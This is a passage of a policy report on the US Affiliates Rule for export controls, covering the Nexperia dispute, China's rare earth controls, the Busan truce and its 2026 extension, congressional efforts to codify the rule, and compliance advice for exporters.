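The rule covered Nexperia from 29 September. In *Nexperia hit by expanded US restrictions* (van Gerven, 2025), the company calls the measures "too broad and too heavy-handed" and plans to appeal. Van Gerven also reports that US firms would have to stop supplying it with restricted technology in two months. The delay matches the Temporary General License, which let suppliers keep shipping to covered companies in the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, but not to Nexperia's plants in China or Malaysia. BIS suspended the rule before the licence expired, so the European sites never faced the full restrictions.

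### The Dutch order and China's export block

On 30 September, the day after the rule took effect, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods. No minister had used the law before. For up to a year, the order let Karremans block decisions by Nexperia that could harm its production, knowledge or survival, while normal production continued.

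Karremans explained the order to parliament on 14 October, in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He accused Zhang of improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned and that was not part of Nexperia. Bloomberg's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025) cited people close to the situation who said Zhang had planned to ship machines out of Nexperia's German and British sites and transfer patents to China.

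Several Nexperia executives began a separate case on 1 October at the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes over how companies are run. On 7 October, the court suspended Zhang as a director, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. DutchNews reports that Zhang had ordered Nexperia to buy $200 million of wafers from another of his companies, although Nexperia needed only about a third of that. The judges found that this showed a conflict of interest and "bordered on recklessness".

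China responded on 4 October by requiring a licence for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites. In a second letter under the same title, dated 19 November, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs attributes chip shortages to long waits and uncertainty over these licences, and reports that some customers had to stop production. Nexperia's plants in Malaysia and the Philippines operated as usual. Honda cut production at a plant in Canada in October, according to Morningstar's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*.

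Chips began leaving China again in November, after the US and Chinese governments announced an arrangement as part of their wider truce. Karremans suspended the Dutch order on 19 November. The court's measures remained in force, so Zhang did not return and Wingtech did not regain control.

### How much of this the rule caused

China's licence requirement, which followed the Dutch order, caused the shortage at carmakers. The shortage did not depend on any US company refusing to supply Nexperia. It is harder to tell whether the Netherlands would have acted without the Affiliates Rule.

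Karremans told parliament that he had acted without being instructed by, or consulting, any other country. Some members doubted this. In a debate on 4 December 2025, Volt's Dassen said he found it almost unimaginable that the United States had not been actively involved (Tweede Kamer, *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*). The timing and the June minutes give some support to that suspicion, but the minutes show only that US officials wanted a new chief executive, not that they asked for the order.

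The order would not have freed Nexperia from the US restrictions either, because it left Wingtech's shareholding unchanged. The court put the shares under an administrator but did not change who owned them. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* confirms that they still belong to Yuching Holding, a Wingtech subsidiary. The Dutch government also had its own reasons to intervene, since the alleged transfers would have threatened European chip production whether or not BIS had changed its rules.

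The prospect of US restrictions seems to have made the conflict worse. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and found indications that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions". Zhang no longer kept to agreements with the ministry, limited the powers of European managers and announced their dismissal. Van Gerven (2025) similarly reports in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* that Zhang resisted changes that would have shielded the company from the US restrictions.

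Most plausibly, the expected rule intensified an existing dispute over who should run Nexperia. Zhang's conduct in that dispute led to the Dutch intervention, and China's reaction to the intervention caused the shortage. The carmakers' losses therefore shouldn't be counted as a cost of complying with the rule, although the rule may have contributed to them indirectly.

### Nexperia in late 2026

The dispute continued after BIS suspended the rule, and Nexperia has in effect split in two. By March 2026, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*, Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary was building an independent supply chain and had produced small batches of components on its own 12-inch wafers. The court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia say Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, and with outside manufacturers, to replace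 the lost supply.

Wingtech and Nexperia are suing each other. Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan ($1.12 billion) from Nexperia and other defendants, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (Zhang Jie, 2026). A court in Dongguan, in southern China, has frozen about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and an affiliate, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia wants $2 billion from Wingtech and three others.

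On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or its search for investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports, citing Wingtech's filing, that fines for disobeying could reach €300 million in total. Wingtech must also withdraw a demand in the Dongguan case to receive all of Nexperia's shares free of charge if the Dutch investigation continues. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

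The officials may now look for buyers for a majority or minority stake, but say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership. Wingtech, however, says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest, which outside investors would control. Wingtech rejected this as "expropriation".

If BIS restored the Affiliates Rule in January 2027, the rule would still cover Nexperia after the sale of a minority stake, because Wingtech would keep more than half of the company. If Wingtech's share fell below 50 percent and no other listed party held a stake, the rule would no longer cover the business outside China, though Wingtech's remaining stake would still be a red flag. The Chinese companies would stay covered as long as Wingtech owned at least half of them. The officials have already cited export controls as a reason not to return control to Wingtech,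 warning that doing so could seriously endanger Nexperia's ability to keep operating.

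## China's rare earth controls, the Busan truce and the suspension

On 9 October 2025, five days after China blocked Nexperia's deliveries, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced export controls on rare earths that would apply to manufacturers around the world. By early November the US government had agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule, and China had agreed to suspend the new controls.

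### China's measures of 9 October

Rare earths are a group of metals used in strong magnets and, in small amounts, in chipmaking. MOFCOM issued its export controls that day in six announcements, which the law firm Pillsbury lists as Nos. 55 to 58, 61 and 62. One required licences for high-energy lithium batteries and graphite anode materials from 8 November, according to Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies*. Another restricted rare earth technology. China also put several foreign companies, including the chip analysis firm TechInsights, on its "unreliable entity list" the same day, according to Geopolitechs.

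No. 61 had the widest reach because it applied to goods made outside China. Under China's Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would need a Chinese permit to send certain goods from one foreign country to another. The notice covers seven rare earths, including samarium, dysprosium and terbium, in various forms. It also covers some of the magnets that contain them, parts with those magnets inside, and sputtering targets, the blocks of material from which chipmakers deposit thin films on wafers. A permit was required in three cases:

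- **Goods from China.** Any listed item that originated in China, from 9 October.
- **Foreign goods with Chinese content.** Magnets, targets and parts made abroad, from 1 December, if the listed Chinese rare earths in them made up at least 0.1 percent of their value.
- **Foreign goods made with Chinese technology.** Listed items made abroad using Chinese methods of mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling, also from 1 December.

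For a motor part worth $200, the 0.1 percent threshold is 20 cents of Chinese material. Each seller also had to give the next buyer a declaration of the Chinese content, so that companies further down the supply chain could make the same calculation. In *China tightens export controls on rare earths*, the law firm CMS compares the second and third cases to the US de minimis rule, which counts US content in foreign goods, and the US foreign direct product rule.

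The notice also has a 50 percent ownership test. MOFCOM would in principle refuse permits for exports to foreign military users, to companies on its control and watch lists, and to any subsidiary in which such a company held 50 percent or more. The notice does not provide for adding up the stakes of several listed owners. The American rule would cover a company owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 20 percent by another, but the Chinese rule might not.

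The important clause for AI would have had MOFCOM decide case by case on goods for developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and the equipment and materials for producing them. MOFCOM would have treated goods for AI research with potential military uses the same way. The clause would have given China some say over supplies to the foreign plants that make advanced AI chips.

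### Whether China was retaliating

The announcements came ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect. MOFCOM is unlikely to have written all six in that time, although the timing makes retaliation an obvious explanation. China had a public holiday from 1 to 8 October, which left one working day between the two dates, and No. 61 needed approval from the State Council, China's cabinet.

Much of the groundwork for these controls was already in place. CLS Fintech's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025) includes a ministry statement noting that China had put rare earth technologies on a restricted list in 2001 and had controlled exports of some rare earths since April 2025. China had also run a campaign against mineral smuggling during 2025. CMS points out that the legal power to control foreign-made goods came from Article 49 of China's existing dual-use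 regulations.

China's controls could still have been retaliation even if they were prepared early, because China could anticipate the American rule. The law firm Steptoe had already described remarks by BIS officials indicating that the agency would issue a 50 percent rule with immediate effect. MOFCOM could have prepared a response and waited for BIS to act.

On 9 October, China's commerce ministry justified the controls by accusing foreign companies of passing Chinese rare earths to military users. It did not mention the Affiliates Rule. Three days later, in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Recent Economic and Trade Policies and Measures*, it again called the controls a normal improvement to China's export control system. Asked about President Trump's threat of a 100 percent tariff, it complained that the US had introduced a string of restrictions "in just 20 days" after trade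 talks in Madrid. It cited new Entity List and sanctions listings, port fees on Chinese ships, and the Affiliates Rule, which it said affected thousands of Chinese companies.

In those same remarks the ministry described China's new port fees on American ships as countermeasures and "passive defense", but it did not use either term for the rare earth controls. Xinhua's *China to optimize rare earth export controls, facilitate legitimate trade* (2025) quotes a ministry spokesperson on 16 October as denying that the controls targeted any country. This difference in wording is some evidence that the controls were not retaliation. However, the ministry was defending them on grounds of national security and non-proliferation, and admitting retaliation would have undercut that defence. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, summarised the Chinese complaint that week as one about US attacks during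 trade talks, with the 50 percent rule and the US port fees as the examples.

The two governments also disagree about whether China warned the US about the controls beforehand. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Fox News that "we were not notified", while MOFCOM said it had told the US through a dialogue on export controls. Pekingnology's *Beijing, Washington had talks on trade "at the working level"* raises the possibility that someone in the US government received the message and did not tell Greer. MOFCOM did not say when it gave notice. If it did so before 29 September, the argument that the controls were retaliation for the Affiliates Rule would be much weaker.

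MOFCOM probably had most of the controls prepared and used the September US measures as the occasion to announce them. The Affiliates Rule was one of several grievances, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the new listings and the port fees.

### The exchange at Busan

Negotiators settled the terms in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan at the end of October. *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the Outcomes of China-U.S. Economic and Trade Consultations* describes three main exchanges.

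| What the United States would do | What China would do |
|---|---|
| Suspend the Affiliates Rule for one year | Suspend the 9 October export controls for one year |
| Remove a 10 percent tariff linked to fentanyl and keep a 24 percent tariff suspended for another year | Adjust its countermeasures against those tariffs |
| Suspend its measures against Chinese shipping for one year | Suspend its countermeasures for one year |

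The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (1 November 2025) lists the same American concessions but more Chinese ones. China would buy at least 12 million tonnes of US soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years. It would stop shipping certain fentanyl chemicals to North America, end its investigations of US chip companies and allow exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants to resume.

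The two governments described the minerals terms differently. The White House said China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which it called "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". MOFCOM promised only to suspend the measures of 9 October. China's formal suspension in November covered the six announcements of that date and left the April 2025 controls on rare earth exports in place, so a US magnet buyer could still need a Chinese licence.

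Unlike the White House, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) paired the suspension of the Affiliates Rule with a particular Chinese concession, the suspension of the rare earth controls. Its account is the best evidence that the US traded one for the other. The trade is not proof of why China imposed the controls, since negotiators can trade unrelated measures.

### Leverage or a security control

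The case for the trade is that the US gave up little for what it got. It suspended a six-week-old rule that BIS had barely begun to apply, and kept the power to list subsidiaries by name. In return, China suspended controls that could have interrupted supplies of magnets and chipmaking materials worldwide. The rule was also due to return automatically after a year, so the US might be able to use it again.

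How good this bargain was for the US depends on whether China imposed the rare earth controls in retaliation for the Affiliates Rule. If it did, the US suspended the rule to get relief from a problem the rule had caused. If China was going to impose the controls anyway, the rule gave American negotiators something to offer that they would otherwise have lacked.

A group of senators argued that the administration should not have negotiated over the rule. In a letter that Senator Wyden's office published, they reminded the administration that BIS had called the Entity List a "vital tool" that worked only if restrictions extended to affiliates. Just over a month later, they wrote, "you have traded it away". Their main example, according to MeriTalk, was the telecoms company Huawei, for which BIS had to list at least 149 subsidiaries in what the senators called "a whack-a-mole effort".

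The senators also warned that affiliates would have a year to restructure before the rule came back. The objection is fair, and the later extension gives them 14 months. A listed owner could sell enough shares to fall just below 50 percent, or move them to a friendly individual whom BIS has not listed. It is less clear how much the suspension added to this risk, because companies could read about the coming rule for months before BIS published it, and a parent that really sells its majority stake gives up something of value.

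A more lasting drawback may be that China now expects to negotiate over the rule. On 11 November 2025, the day after the suspension began, MOFCOM said the two countries would discuss what should follow it, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025). BIS had already set the date for the rule's return. If each deadline leads to another extension, the threat of reinstating the rule will give the United States less leverage in the next round of talks, while companies on the Entity List keep buying through subsidiaries.

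### The suspension and its extension

BIS suspended every change the Affiliates Rule had made to the EAR, effective 10 November 2025. The Federal Register notice set out two phases. In the first, which ended on 9 November 2026, the rule would have no effect while BIS continued to study the risks from unlisted affiliates. In the second, starting on 10 November 2026 and "extending indefinitely", the same provisions would return without any further decision.

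Companies took that date seriously. In August 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked BIS for a meeting about the rule (*Request for Meeting Regarding the BIS Affiliates Rule*, 2026). At the end of the month the law firm Parker Poe told hospitals, universities and banks, as well as manufacturers, to prepare for the rule's reinstatement (*New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks Across Industries*, 2026).

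US and Chinese negotiators held their eighth round of talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). On the last day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would be extended. BIS published its part of the extension on 9 November, the final day of the original suspension.

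On the same day, China made a decision that AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) describes as in effect a two-month extension of the truce. China's controls on foreign-made rare earth goods are now due to start on 11 January 2027, according to Global Trade Alert's *Government announces export controls for foreign entities on rare earths*. MOFCOM extended by two months its suspension of the export ban on 16 US companies and organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It also extended the suspension of its measures against 11 entities on the unreliable entity list by two months.

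China banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US in 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). If the rest of the truce lapsed on 10 January, American buyers would have about two and a half more weeks before this ban returned.

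The American text is not quite clear about when the suspension ends. The summary extends it "through January 10, 2027", which includes that day, but the line that gives the stay its legal effect says "until January 10, 2027", which could mean that the rule returns on the 10th. BIS probably means to include the last day, since the first suspension ran "until November 9, 2026" and the rule was to return on 10 November. The rule would then return on 11 January, the same day as China's controls. Since 10 January is a Sunday, the difference will affect few shipments, but it is safer for an exporter with goods leaving that day to assume that the rule applies.

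BIS did not consider the public comments on the Affiliates Rule when it wrote the suspension or the extension, and left them for "future, subsequent rulemakings". It has therefore not responded to the US-China Business Council's proposals. The rule will return in its original wording unless BIS issues another document first.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, less than two months before the new deadline. They agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a warm meeting that left large disagreements over AI chips and export controls unresolved. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit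 Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

The BIS rule on remote access to AI chips took effect on the day of the meeting. Analysts told CNA, in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), that the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could test the truce. By early December, neither government had announced what would happen to the Affiliates Rule after 10 January. Another short extension seems most likely because both sides chose one in November and China's controls are due to return at the same time.

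### Attempts to settle the matter in Congress

An ownership test in a statute would be much harder to give up in negotiations, because BIS could not suspend it on its own. Representative Self had introduced a bill to create such a test before BIS published its rule. His bill, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 4530* (2025), would require the Commerce Department to apply licence requirements to affiliates at least half owned, in aggregate, by parties on the Entity List or MEU List.

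Other House Republicans supported the idea. The day after the Affiliates Rule took effect, Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted to write it into law, according to Inside Trade's *House wants to codify Entity List subsidiary rule* (2025). Ten days after the suspension began, Representative Michael McCaul was working on a similar bill, according to Fortnam's *Rep. McCaul plans legislation to create '50 percent' Entity List rule* (2025).

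On 5 March 2026, Elizabeth Warren and ten other Democratic senators introduced a resolution to cancel the suspension, *S.J. Res. 112* (2026), using a procedure that lets Congress overturn an agency's rule. On 30 April they used a petition to move it out of committee and on to the Senate calendar. Congress Docket's *S.J.Res. 112* (2026) showed no further action as of June. Even if Congress had passed the resolution, Trump could have vetoed it. The resolution names only the first suspension, so passing it now would not clearly cancel the extension.

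A narrower proposal, the MATCH Act, would apply restrictions like those of the Entity List to chip plants run by five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and by their subsidiaries and affiliates. Senator Kim's office describes it in a summary mainly as a measure on chipmaking equipment. It would not cover subsidiaries of the other companies on the Entity List. All of these proposals will lapse unless they pass by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. The suspension ends a week later.

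### What exporters must do during the suspension

An exporter does not currently need a licence merely because listed parties own at least half of a customer. It still needs one if BIS has listed the customer by name, and BIS has kept adding companies during the truce, including Megaspeed in November 2026. The licence requirements for advanced chips and military end users remain in force, as does OFAC's 50 percent rule, which was not part of the Busan exchange.

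Red Flag 29 is suspended with the rest of the rule, so an exporter that cannot establish a listed owner's share of a customer does not need a licence for that reason alone. But the older ban on knowingly supplying a front for a listed party still applies. An exporter that sells servers to a listed firm's subsidiary should therefore ask where they will be installed and who will use them, and keep a record of the answers.

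Exporters need to check orders for delivery after 10 January now. If a company agrees in December to ship networking equipment in February to a Malaysian firm that is 60 percent owned by a listed Chinese company, the sale may not need a licence when the contract is signed but may need one, with a presumption of denial, when the goods ship. The exporter could bring the delivery forward or add a contract term allowing it to cancel if the rule returns. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* recommended using the first year of the suspension to improve ownership checks, and that advice is more urgent now.

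Manufacturers that use Chinese rare earths also have to plan for China's controls, which could return on the same day as the Affiliates Rule. Pillsbury advises them to keep tracing the Chinese content in their products. A German company that makes chip equipment with American parts and Chinese magnets might need a US licence to sell to one customer and a Chinese permit to sell to another, depending on who owns each customer.

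Companies should also review their shipments from the six weeks when the rule was in force. The suspension took effect on 10 November 2025, and BIS did not state that it excused earlier violations. A shipment in October 2025 to a company that the rule covered, without a licence or an exception, may therefore still be a breach, even if the exporter did not know who owned the buyer. The exporter should first check whether the Temporary General License or the relief for goods already in transit applied. If neither did, it should take legal advice on whether to disclose the shipment to BIS voluntarily, which can reduce a penalty. It should keep the documents until at least the autumn of 2030, because the EAR requires exporters to keep records for five years.
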